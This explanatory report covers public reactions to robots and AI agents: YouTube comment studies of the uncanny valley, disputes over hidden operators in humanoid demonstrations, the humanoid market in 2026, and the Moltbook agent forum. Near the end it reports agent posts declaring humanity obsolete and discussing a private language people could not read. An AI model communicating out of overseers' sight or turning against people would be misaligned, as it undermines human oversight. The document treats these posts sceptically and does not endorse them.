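In August 2020, Ratajczyk downloaded comments on short YouTube videos of robots and kept the 33 robots with more than 200 usable comments each, which left 224,544 comments on 1,515 videos. That was enough robots to plot a curve of comment sentiment against human-likeness. A public database had human-likeness scores from 0 to 100 for most of the robots. Software scored each comment by adding up the values of its emotional words, using a list that rates each word from −5 to 5. For example, "It'll be scary when they put guns in their hands" scores −3, from −2 for "scary" and −1 for "guns".

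The more humanlike the robot, the more negative the comments, and the more common words such as "creepy" and "weird" became. Human likeness accounted for about a quarter of the variation between robots. A straight line fitted the robots better than a curve, after a penalty for the curve's extra complexity. A curve fitted better when Ratajczyk considered only facial features, such as whether a robot had eyes and a mouth. Comments were most positive for robots with fairly complete faces and most negative for those with the most complete ones. Since comments did not recover at the far end, he suggests that the shape is closer to a cliff than a valley, though it is also possible that no robot of the time looked human enough for comments to improve again.

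This evidence is weaker than the number of comments suggests. The curve is based on 33 robots, and only six of them scored above 67 for human likeness. Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Spot supplied 68% of the comments but count as two points on the graph. Some robots also fall far from the curve. Bina48, a humanlike head and shoulders that scored 73, drew eerie words at more than three times the rate of Jiajia, a full-bodied android that scored 93.

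Taller robots also had lower average scores, with a drop of about 0.4 for each extra metre of height. Ratajczyk found that commenters used more words about play and fun for small robots, which partly explained the difference, but he found no evidence that large robots drew more negative comments because they seemed threatening.

### Why the valley is still disputed

Studies using other methods disagree about how liking changes with human likeness. *Understanding the Uncanny* reports a clear uncanny valley in a laboratory experiment in which 72 people looked at pictures of 60 robots and humans. In an online experiment by Katharina Kühne and colleagues, summarised in Robophilosophy's *The Uncanny Social Robot*, likeability fell as human likeness rose. A 2015 review that Ratajczyk discusses found that liking rose steadily with human likeness. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis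 by Mara, Appel and Gnambs of people's responses to robots, calls the findings on Mori's hypothesis inconclusive.

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Mori's word for the response, *shinwakan*, has no exact English equivalent, and translators have used both "familiarity" and "affinity". Studies have measured warmth, eeriness, likability, comfort and acceptance, which may not change together. "Humanlike" can also refer to a robot's face, its movements or its apparent mind, and a robot that looks convincing in a photograph may move badly in a video.

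The cause is just as unsettled. One explanation is that people feel uneasy when they can't tell whether something is human or machine. Another is that mismatched parts disturb them, such as realistic skin around artificial eyes. A third is that people perceive a face as a whole, so slightly wrong spacing between features disturbs them even if each feature looks fine. *Understanding the Uncanny* reports that both unusual features and uncertainty about the category caused aversion, so more than one explanation may be right.

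People may also find it disturbing when a machine seems able to feel. In a virtual-reality experiment that Ratajczyk cites, participants found the same characters eerier when they believed AI, rather than a person, controlled them. In his own experiment with 116 people, appearance affected eeriness, but participants' beliefs about the controller did not reliably affect it on their own.

Comments help test the idea that humanlike robots seem eerie because people fear being replaced or overthrown by them. If that were the cause, those fears should appear more often under videos of humanlike robots than under videos of other robots, but Strait and colleagues found no such difference. Comments can't do much to separate the other explanations, because someone who writes "creepy" rarely says whether they were reacting to the eyes, the skin or the idea that the robot has a mind.

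### Admiration, jokes and fears

Ratajczyk divided the 33 robots into four groups by human likeness and looked for adjectives that were unusually common in comments on each group.

| Human-likeness score | Robots in the group include | Typical adjectives include |
|---|---|---|
| 0–37 | Atlas, Spot, Cozmo | good, cool, awesome, great |
| 37–67 | Asimo, Pepper, Nao | human, cool, little, cute |
| 67–85 | Sophia, Bina48, Han | human, nuclear, fake, creepy, scary |
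| 85–100 | Erica, Jiajia, Nadine | human, real, beautiful, realistic, scary |

Viewers of the more mechanical robots mostly expressed admiration, while viewers of the androids also discussed whether the robots looked real. The word "nuclear" probably comes from something said in one video, which can easily happen in a group of only three robots.

For *Public Perception of Android Robots* (2018), Vlachos and Tan collected 10,301 comments in October 2016 on videos of four androids and used a program to find topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. The program produced three groups, which they named human–robot relationships, technical specifications and the "science fiction valley". The science fiction group included "creepy", "uncanny", "job", "kill" and Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Another common word was "synth", the name for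 artificial humans in the video game *Fallout*. "Lol" was among the 30 leading words in each of the three groups.

Explicit fears were a small part of the discussion. "Kill" appeared in 263 comments (less than 3% of the total) and "job" in 178 (less than 2%), and some of those were surely jokes. More than 85% of the people who rated the four videos chose "like", though a viewer who enjoyed a video could still have found the android creepy.

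Strait and colleagues also found that fears of replacement or a takeover were less common than remarks about creepiness. Videos with more takeover comments had more negative comments overall (a correlation of −0.46), and the researchers suggest that the idea of a robot apocalypse makes people view real robots more negatively. The link may be partly circular, since coders will usually label a comment about the end of humanity as negative. In the study by Hover and colleagues, according to Ratajczyk's summary, the less humanlike robots were more likely to seem threatening. Making a robot look more like a machine may therefore make it less creepy without making it less threatening.

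Sexual remarks outnumbered all of these under some videos. Strait and colleagues labelled 44% of comments on very humanlike female robots as sexual or objectifying, compared with 4% of those on the male ones. The comments under those videos are better evidence of how some users write about women's bodies than of what they think the robots can do.

### Pity for a kicked robot

In early 2015, Boston Dynamics released a video in which someone kicks Spot, its dog-like robot, to show how well it keeps its balance. Küster and colleagues recount that Twitter users told the company to "stop kicking those poor robots".

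Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) analysed 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people mistreating robots in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*. Some videos were company demonstrations, including one in which a man pushes Atlas with a hockey stick. Others showed people harassing delivery robots on the street or internet celebrities kicking a humanoid. Negative comments were the largest group by most of their measures, and many expressed sympathy. "Poor robot" appeared 379 times in negative comments on humanoids, counting only comments that received the same label from three of the programs they used to classify sentiment.

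Animal-like robots, humanoids and wheeled delivery carts drew nearly the same mix of positive, neutral and negative comments, and the small differences were statistically significant only because the sample was so large. Laboratory studies, by contrast, have usually found more sympathy for humanlike robots. The carts had human names such as Austin, and some had lights for eyes, which may have been enough to make viewers respond to them much as they did to humanoids.

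Boston Dynamics released the hockey-stick video as a demonstration of balance, and it also showed Atlas doing ordinary tasks. Tolj and colleagues found that the comments concentrated on the brief shoving. Much of the audience discussed how people should treat robots.

Tolj and colleagues counted pity and anger at the robot's mistreatment as negative and amusement at it as positive, so negative comments often expressed sympathy for the robot. Ratajczyk's results may have the same problem. Atlas averaged −0.09 on his scale, while NASA's Valkyrie, another humanoid of almost the same height, averaged 1.02. Viewers may have disliked or feared Atlas more, but they may also have felt sorry for it, and adding up word values, as his program does, can't separate these reactions.

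### Jokes that software cannot read

Tolj and colleagues used six programs to label every comment. One used a word list, two were language models adapted to Twitter posts, and three were small general-purpose chatbot models. All six gave the same label to only 26.5% of the comments.

References to science fiction caused many of the disagreements. The general-purpose models usually labelled mentions of Skynet or the dystopian series *Black Mirror* as negative, while the other programs usually labelled them neutral. A line from *The Simpsons*, "I, for one, welcome our new overlords", appeared 80 times among comments that the word-list program and the Twitter models all labelled positive. The commenters were joking about a takeover, but some may also have been worried about one, and a single label can't show both.

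People found the task hard too. Two annotators labelled 900 of the most-liked comments and agreed on 76%. On the comments where they agreed, the general-purpose models matched them 82–85% of the time and the word list 63%. The general-purpose models had an advantage because the researchers gave them the labelling rules, including how to treat science fiction.

Tolj and colleagues then looked separately at the comments that all six programs labelled the same way. This made the labels more reliable but removed much of the humour, and no science-fiction references remained among the negative comments. Plainly sad or angry comments therefore form a large majority of that set partly because of the filter.

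Ratajczyk's word counts have a simpler weakness in that they score "not scary" the same as "scary". He tried to correct for negation, but many commenters use no punctuation, so the program reversed the meaning of words in neighbouring sentences. Vlachos and Tan deliberately kept ironic comments, reasoning that people would make the same jokes if they met an android. That is reasonable for studying how people react, but it doesn't help show what they believe.

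### Who comments, and where

Very few viewers write anything. When Tolj and colleagues collected their data, the hockey-stick video had about 40.7 million views and 47,104 comments, or one comment for every 865 views. YouTube does not publish commenters' ages, sexes or countries. Strait and colleagues suspect that the commenters they studied were mostly white and male, which could have raised the share of sexual remarks. YouTube also recommends robot videos to people who have watched others, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

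The platform also affects which comments researchers find. Strait and colleagues used the top comments on each video, the ones YouTube showed first. Early comments can set the tone for later ones, and many people click "like" on a joke instead of writing their own. The choice of videos matters at least as much. Tolj and colleagues searched for phrases such as "robot bullied", and six of their 13 videos came from a single channel about delivery robots. They also summarise another study, in which 2,067 TikTok comments on real-world encounters with delivery robots were largely positive and commenters often called the robots cute.

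The same robot can also get different reactions on different sites. In *It Is Really Interesting How That Small Robot Impacts Humans*, Łupkowski, Danilewicz and colleagues (2022) read 2,635 Reddit and YouTube comments about Vector, a fist-sized toy robot. About 80% of the comments on each site showed no anthropomorphism, but most of the rest fell into different categories on the two sites.

| Share of comments that did anthropomorphise Vector | Reddit | YouTube |
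|---|---|---|
| Robot makes its own decisions | 47% | 9% |
| Writer has feelings for the robot | 8% | 55% |

Łupkowski and colleagues think many of the Reddit users owned a Vector and described what it did at home, while YouTube users reacted to a few minutes of video. Someone who read only the YouTube comments would conclude that people love Vector but rarely think of it as making decisions.

Comments are good evidence of which reactions viewers have and how they describe them. Comparing robots on the same site is also useful, though different robots may attract different viewers. The percentages do not apply to the public, because measuring the public's reactions requires a representative survey. If 5% of comments call a robot creepy, the people who wrote the other 95% may also have found it creepy but written about something else. A joke about Skynet doesn't reveal when, or whether, its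 writer expects AGI.

Most of this evidence is also about old robots. Strait and colleagues used videos from 2006 to 2015, and Ratajczyk stopped collecting data in 2020. Even in the 2026 study by Tolj and colleagues, 61% of the comments came from two Boston Dynamics videos released in 2016 and 2018. That study's only humanoid video from after 2017 is a 15-second clip of celebrities kicking and mocking a robot.

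## How do audiences decide whether a humanoid robot demonstration is genuine?

Many viewers of recent humanoid videos argue about whether the robot is real, but they mean different things by "real." Some suspect that there is no machine, only a person in a suit or a computer-generated image. Others accept that the machine exists but think a hidden person is controlling it. Proving that the robot is a machine doesn't rule out a hidden operator.

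At a Tesla event in October 2024, guests who were chatting with human operators believed they were talking to a machine. Viewers made the opposite mistake in November 2025, when they took a robot made by the Chinese carmaker XPeng for a person in a costume.

### Believing too much

Tesla unveiled a driverless taxi at the Warner Bros. studio lot in Hollywood, where about half a dozen of its Optimus humanoids also mixed with the guests. Human operators supplied the robots' voices and gestures. *Elon Musk's Optimus bot stole the show at Tesla's robo-taxi unveil* (Hetzner, 2024) describes the robots talking, playing rock-paper-scissors and pouring drinks. The founder of a Tesla owners' club said, "Crazy, I'm talking to a robot."

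The mistake was easy to make. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told the crowd that the robots "will walk among you" without mentioning operators. Guests could also see the robots respond to them, which ruled out a fixed routine and made autonomy seem like the obvious explanation.

Some people had better information. One guest asked a robot directly, and its operator replied, "Today I'm assisted by a human." A guest who remembered the clip Musk had shared nine months earlier, of Optimus folding a shirt, had good reason to ask, because attentive viewers had spotted the operator's hand in the frame.

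Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* reports that Milan Kovac, an engineer on the project, wrote about the robots the following week, "of course they were human assisted to some extent". The assistance had not been obvious to Jeremy Judkins, who makes videos about Tesla and complained that the company had given no hint of it. Hetzner overstates the case in writing that the robots showed no true artificial intelligence, since they walked out under their own control, according to the account based on Christian Hubicki's interview.

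Once people knew about the operators, they could judge the event as a test of hardware. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said the event demonstrated agility and range of movement, and he saw no significant progress. Omar Qazi, a prominent Tesla supporter, was impressed that a remote-controlled robot could walk through a crowd without hurting anyone. They disagreed about how good the robot was, but neither attributed the operators' conversation to its software.

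In June 2026 Qualia, a small company that builds software for training robots and makes no hardware, posted a video of a fake humanoid robot walking into a wood-panelled kitchen and washing the dishes. In the caption, Qualia said it trains models that make a robot work "on the floor, not in a demo". Tangermann reports in *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot* that confused viewers questioned the company until its founder, Fabian Kerj, admitted that "the humanoid is not a real robot" but said the video had got their attention.

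Some viewers had suspected a trick from the start because the robot moved so much like a person. They were right, but the same reasoning had been badly wrong seven months earlier.

### Doubting too much

XPeng presented its humanoid IRON in Guangzhou in November 2025. The robot walked like a fashion model, with soft artificial skin covering its whole body, and many people online decided there was a person inside. The suspicion had a precedent in Tesla's 2021 announcement of its own humanoid, when the company had no robot to show and an actor in a bodysuit danced on stage instead.

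XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, went back on stage a day later to prove that IRON was not a human. His team cut open the covering on one of the robot's legs with scissors to expose the machinery, and it walked again. New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) quotes him calling this a "rather forced last-resort solution".

Even this did not convince everyone. Under the New Atlas article, one reader wrote, "Can't fool me, that's obviously an amputee." Another thought investors should have asked XPeng to remove the fabric from the head as well, and later suggested that the performer might be a woman with slender hands inside jointed gloves. A third reader couldn't tell whether the others were serious. There were only eight comments, and some were probably jokes, but they show how a determined sceptic can explain away new evidence, in this case by taking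 a mechanical leg as a sign that the performer is an amputee.

Using the scissors proved that IRON had a mechanical leg and made a person in a suit very unlikely. It could not show who or what controlled the walk, or whether IRON could do anything else. PC Gamer's *Xpeng CEO demonstrates the company's latest sashaying robot* accepts that the robot is real and asks what it is for, noting that it had walked across a completely flat surface. XPeng planned to use it as a tour guide and shop assistant. The doubters drew attention away from the more useful question of what the robot was for by making people argue about the suit.

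### A hand near the head

In December 2025, an Optimus robot handing out bottles of water at Tesla's "Autonomy Visualized" event in Miami knocked some off the table, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Many viewers of the video thought that an operator had taken off a virtual-reality headset while the robot was still copying the movement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reports that the cause was unknown and that Tesla did not immediately respond to questions.

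Viewers made the same argument about a different company's robot in May 2026, when one of Figure's humanoids touched its head during a livestream. The strength of the argument depends on how much more often the gesture occurs with an operator than without one, and on how likely an operator was in the first place. Probability theory combines the two by multiplication:

odds of an operator after seeing the gesture = odds before × (chance of the gesture with an operator ÷ chance of the gesture without one).

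Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gesture is ten times as likely when there is an operator as when there isn't. A viewer who thought the odds of an operator were even beforehand should now put them at 10 to 1. A viewer who started at 1 to 20 should now put them at 1 to 2, and so should still think there was probably no operator. Tesla had used hidden operators before, so suspicion was more reasonable in Miami than it would have been for a company without that history.

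The length of the video matters too. If an autonomous robot raises a hand to its head once every 50 hours on average, it has about a one in 3,000 chance of doing so in a one-minute clip, but a 15% chance in an eight-hour broadcast. A crowd that watches for hours will eventually find an odd moment to share.

An autonomous robot could also make this exact gesture. Developers often train robots on recordings of human operators, and if some recordings include an operator reaching for the headset at the end of a session, a robot could learn to copy the motion. No public account shows that this happened in Miami, but the possibility means that even a perfect imitation of someone removing a headset would not prove that an operator had just removed one.

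Musk has said that Optimus acted autonomously on other occasions. In October 2025 he wrote that a martial-arts video showed "AI, not tele-operated", and later that month he told investors that nobody was controlling the robot that performed kung fu at a film premiere. He added that many people had walked past it thinking it was a person. Even if both statements are true, someone could have been controlling the robot in Miami.

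### When the company admits to operators

When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said openly that remote operators would help with chores the robot could not yet do alone. Buyers therefore knew about the operators, but not how soon the robot would stop needing them. A year later NEO, which costs $20,000, still needed a remote operator for most tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

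Disclosing that a person is operating the robot also makes failures easier to interpret. In one widely discussed video, a teleoperated NEO failed to close a dishwasher. A person was choosing the movements, so poor autonomous software cannot explain the failure. The likely causes are the robot's hands, its balance, the operator's view or the connection, and better decision-making software would not fix all of those.

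### Figure's livestream

The longest public test came in May 2026, when Figure, a US robot maker, broadcast its F.03 humanoids sorting packages at its headquarters in San Jose, California. The robot on duty had to find the barcode on each package and place the package on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. Two others waited on chargers, ready to take over. Brett Adcock, the chief executive, had aimed for an eight-hour shift, but the robots ran for about 200 hours and handled 249,560 packages, or one every 2.9 seconds.

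Viewers treated the broadcast as entertainment. They named the robots Bob, Frank and Gary, and some placed bets. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported 10 million views after the first shift and quoted a Reddit user's joke that the robots were "stealing jobs from warehouse workers AND streamers".

Others suspected hidden operators. Adcock replied that the robots were fully autonomous and chose their actions based on camera images. TechRadar believed him, partly because Figure had "no reason to lie", but this overlooks the company's financial interest. According to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, Figure was valued at nearly $40 billion and uses such events to persuade customers and investors. A better reason to believe Adcock is that he made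 a specific claim about a specific broadcast. If it were false, any employee who knew could expose it, and investors could sue. Tesla had made no specific claim in 2024, so it had less to retract. The length of Figure's broadcast is little evidence of autonomy, because operators can work in shifts.

After the first day, Adcock said the robots had sorted more than 30,000 packages with "zero failures". But viewers could see missed grasps and dropped packages. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, pointed out packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the conveyor.

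Both descriptions can be true if they use "failure" differently. Adcock seems to have meant that the work never stopped for good. He explained that a stuck robot resets itself, and that a faulty one can walk away for maintenance while another takes its place. By that measure, a robot that drops a package and carries on has not failed. A warehouse would also count every package placed on the belt the wrong way up. An error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 250 mistakes over the whole run, and one in a hundred would mean about 2,500. A customer can't tell from the package total or the running time which rate is closer.

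Casual viewing doesn't help much either. In ten minutes, a viewer would have seen about 200 packages. If the robots made one mistake in every thousand, four in five of these viewers would have seen no mistakes. People who watched for longer, or who saw only clips of the mistakes, could in good faith have come away with a very different impression.

The robots also picked up the same limited set of packages repeatedly. Humanoid.guide reports that Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor quoted by Business Insider, said the belt ran in a big circle and the exercise tested reliability. In a real sorting centre, the robots would keep facing new shapes, torn labels and leaking boxes.

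Figure also held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern. The intern won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, a margin of 1.5%, averaging 2.79 seconds per package to the robots' 2.83. The robots were therefore close to human speed on this task, which some viewers had doubted. The contest tested only one person, and an experienced sorter might have done better, but the robots could also keep working for much longer than the intern.

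The run is strong evidence that Figure's hands, motors and batteries can last for days, and that its robots can relieve one another and recover from many of their own mistakes. If Adcock's account of how the robots were controlled is accurate, the run is also good evidence that they can do one narrow task autonomously. Howard was impressed by the run's length but said it still looked more like a "science project" than a system ready for a real logistics centre, because picking up and turning over packages is only a small part of the job there.

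Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics was less polite, saying "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He was referring to his company's Digit humanoids, which work for customers such as Amazon and the warehouse operator GXO. Agility competes with Figure, and Digit mostly moves bins rather than turning over loose packages. But paying customers have a stronger reason than a livestream audience to count a robot's errors.

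### How reliable the cues are

Viewers in these cases relied on a handful of cues, some of which are much better than others.

| Cue | Where viewers used it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves too much like a person | Correctly for Qualia, wrongly for IRON | Poor, and getting worse as robots improve |
| A hand goes to the head | Optimus in Miami, Figure's livestream | Weak, unless the company has a history of hidden operators |
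| The robot makes quick, natural conversation | Optimus in 2024 | Poor as a sign of autonomy, since a person can supply the voice, and poor as a sign of an operator now that chatbots can talk |
| An operator is visible in the shot | Optimus folding a shirt | Very good |
| The robot fumbles or drops things | Figure's livestream, NEO | Good evidence that nobody edited out the mistakes, but operators fumble too |
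| The broadcast is long and uncut | Figure's livestream | Good evidence against discarded takes, weak evidence against operators |
| The company states who controls the robot | NEO, Figure's livestream | Fairly good if the statement is about that particular video |
| The feat would be hard for a person | Backflips and dances | Very poor as a guide to useful work |

Admissions deserve more trust than denials because people rarely lie to make their own companies look worse, as Kovac's and Kerj's admissions did. A company would want to claim full autonomy whether or not it was true. Guests at Tesla's event discovered that robots may have human operators even when the company doesn't mention them.

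The most reliable cues, such as a caption or a stray hand at the edge of the picture, are easy to miss, while a strangely human walk attracts attention. Viewers also tend to look for signs of fraud. However, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), robot footage is usually real but rarely shows what a robot can do unaided on an ordinary day.

### Moravec's paradox

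In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained this mismatch, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so it feels difficult. People judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels, so they expect a machine that can do advanced mathematics to load a dishwasher easily.

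Even Karol Hausman, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, includes himself among the people who "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". He told Understanding AI (*Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*, 2026) that acrobatics few humans can manage may be easier for a robot than picking up a Coke can.

The paradox does not explain everything. PC Gamer uses the teleoperated NEO's trouble with a dishwasher as an example, but a human operator was seeing and deciding for the robot, so its lack of those skills can't have been the whole problem. Running is also an ancient skill, and robots have improved at it very quickly. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than any human has run.

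Understanding AI also suggests distinguishing between a robot moving its own body and a robot moving other things. A dancing robot mostly has to predict how its own limbs will move because, as one robotics executive put it, "the floor doesn't do anything". A robot that picks up a pillow, a bag of crisps or a glass of water has to predict how each will bend, crumple or spill. Developers find that much harder to model in a general way, and most paid physical work depends on it.

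Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, that Meta used to train a version of its language model Llama with the roughly one million episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings. Tokens and episodes are different units, so the ratio means little. But most of the text already existed, while somebody has to operate a robot to record each new episode.

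If missing data is the main obstacle, robots could catch up quickly once companies collect enough of it. Researchers disagree about whether more data will be enough. In the MIT Technology Review article, Hurst calls the premise that it will solve the problem fundamentally flawed, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that methods that worked for language do not work for robotics. Moravec's evolutionary story can't settle the dispute, because it explains why people underestimate manipulation but includes no estimate of how long machines will need to learn it.

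Recent tests offer evidence for both sides. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household challenges that he expected to stretch the best systems, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence completed ten within three and a half months, which Holson called "wild". But its robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. To learn to turn a sock inside out, the model needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which included making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new challenges.

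Robots are getting better at learning new tasks from little data. In August 2026, the company Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon announced that its model could learn tasks up to ten minutes long from one video. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task its developers thought they had never trained it to do. They later found a small amount of relevant training data that may explain the result. The developers had misjudged how new the task was to the model, even though they could search its training data.

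### Humanoids at work in late 2026

Companies are shipping many more humanoids than before. About 15,000 left factories in 2025, according to an estimate in the MIT Technology Review article. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to figures HumanoidMegaHub reported that December. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, put third-quarter shipments at 16,500, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

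Shipment figures don't measure how many robots do useful work. According to Counterpoint, most of the growth in shipments came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Performing is much of a robot's job in those places, where people may come partly to look at it. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* adds that customers mostly use Unitree's humanoids for research or demonstrations.

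Humanoid robots do some industrial jobs, but the jobs are narrow. Digit carries containers in warehouses, Figure's robots work on assembly lines, and the Chinese company UBTECH's Walker S2 lifts loads and changes its own battery. Understanding AI explains that companies choose tasks that vary too much for ordinary factory machinery but little enough for the robot to handle. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to put each box into a delivery chute, although the company says newer installations are twice as fast. Staff had to spend about five minutes training it for each new product.

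Agility Robotics' stock-market listing in November 2026 gave outsiders better evidence than videos can. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) takes its main figures from the company's regulatory filing. Agility has contracts worth $300 million to supply 1,000 of its newest Digit robots for three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. The materials for the previous model cost $125,000.

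Black calls this a mismatch, but the comparison is between a yearly fee and a one-off cost, and a Digit would earn back the cost of its materials in 15 months. The other costs are a bigger worry. Understanding AI notes that a robot's purchase price has usually been well under half the cost of deploying it. If Agility has to bear similar costs for installation and support, they could use up most of the remaining $175,000. The company must also find many more customers, since its Oregon factory can in principle build 10,000 robots a year, ten times the number in those contracts.

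Optimists expect those customers to appear. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) reports that Barclays forecasts a $200 billion market by 2035 and Morgan Stanley forecasts $5 trillion by 2050. Musk expects millions of Optimus robots and "universal high income". Morgan Stanley's forecast assumes nearly a billion humanoids in 2050. If about 50,000 are made in 2026, production would have to grow by roughly 44% every year to reach that total, even if no robot ever wore out. Growth has recently been much faster, but from a tiny base, and few industries sustain 44% growth for 25 years.

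The doubters include people who build robots. LeCun said in January 2026 that none of the companies making humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. That same month, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers, claimed that humanoids would match human-level ability within the year. Even Musk said in January that only some Optimus robots were working in Tesla's factories, doing simple tasks. By October, MIT Technology Review found humanoids very likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

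RJ Scaringe, the chief executive of the carmaker Rivian, questions the human shape of these robots. BNN Bloomberg quotes him as saying that people evolved for reasons that have nothing to do with manufacturing. Scaringe has a stake in the argument because he also chairs a company that builds factory robots, but humanoids do have engineering problems. Most legged ones fall over if their motors stop, and the popular Unitree G1 works for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool. A wheeled base is cheaper and stays upright without power, though it can't climb stairs.

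Cost may hold robots back longer than ability does. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covered all autonomous machines that sense and act, including self-driving vehicles and humanoids. It found that robots could perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but were competitive with human workers on price for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A sudden drop in the price of humanoids would shorten that time, and mass production in China might cause one.

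Homes are the hardest setting, because every kitchen is different and mistakes can hurt people. Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) gives the example of a robot that is supposed to pour a cup of tea but pours the boiling water into a baby's cup. Hurst expects it will be ten years before robots do useful work in homes. 1X aimed to put NEO into its first homes sooner, by the end of 2026, but it has excluded families with young children from the tests.

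## How did people interpret AI agents that seemed to act on their own?

A robot's hidden operator has to control it throughout a demonstration, but a software agent's owner can direct it hours in advance with one typed sentence, and readers of its output may never know. This became a public problem in early 2026, when Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, persuaded some prominent people that machines had begun to organise themselves. Two earlier demonstrations of software agents had been much easier to check.

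### Auto-GPT and Devin

In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent. The user typed a goal, such as researching a market. Auto-GPT then prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out by searching the web or saving a file, sent the result back to GPT-4 and repeated the process. Recordings of it working through long lists of steps spread quickly, and some viewers thought they were watching an early form of AGI. But people who downloaded it soon complained that it often got stuck repeating the same steps while they paid for every request to GPT-4.

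A year later the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". In one launch video, the company claimed to show Devin earning money on the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job listing. The client had asked for instructions on running an image-recognition model on Amazon's cloud service, but Devin had produced something else. Some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself.

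Brown was right about the video, but the video was a poor guide to what coding agents would soon do. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) described coding agents that share the work on large projects as the most common example of AI agents working together. By November 2026, Anthropic's best public model could complete to a professional standard about 41% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents. Matt Schlicht, who founded Moltbook, said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and left the programming to AI. The site worked well enough to become world news within days, although its database was open to strangers.

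### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It is a forum like Reddit, with communities for different topics, but only AI agents are supposed to write there. Most of them run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to files and tools on the owner's computer. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. The agent then loads several text files, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality, reads the forum and decides whether to post, comment or vote.

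On the forum's first day, an agent called Dominus described how it researched topics and updated its own memory, and asked whether it was "experiencing something? Or just executing instructions?" *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of the forum's first twelve days, quotes this post and many like it. An agent called DuckBot complained that a day of chatting had left it exhausted. Others declared humanity obsolete, discussed a private language that people could not read, or announced Crustafarianism, a religion based on lobsters and the shedding of shells.

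Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%.

Karpathy hedged with the word "adjacent", but Musk's claim went well beyond the evidence. Even if every post had been autonomous, the forum would have shown that agents could use a website and write fluently about themselves. It would not have shown AI speeding up its own development, which most people who predict a singularity expect to cause it.

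The posts that became famous were also unusual. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched 137,485 posts from the first nine days for words that signal attitudes to people. It found 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to 1, and the anti-human posts were often satirical. People who shared screenshots could pick the strangest few, much as a robotics company can pick its best take. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most popular screenshots showed posts that were linked to human marketing accounts or did not exist.

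### What the exposed database revealed

On 31 January the security company Wiz warned Moltbook that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site sent a database key to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what each visitor can see and change, but Moltbook had not switched those limits on. A stranger could read private messages, take over any agent's account and rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by rewriting one.

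The database listed about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised, or about 88 per person. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a short program, and a person could submit a post under an agent's name without using AI. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

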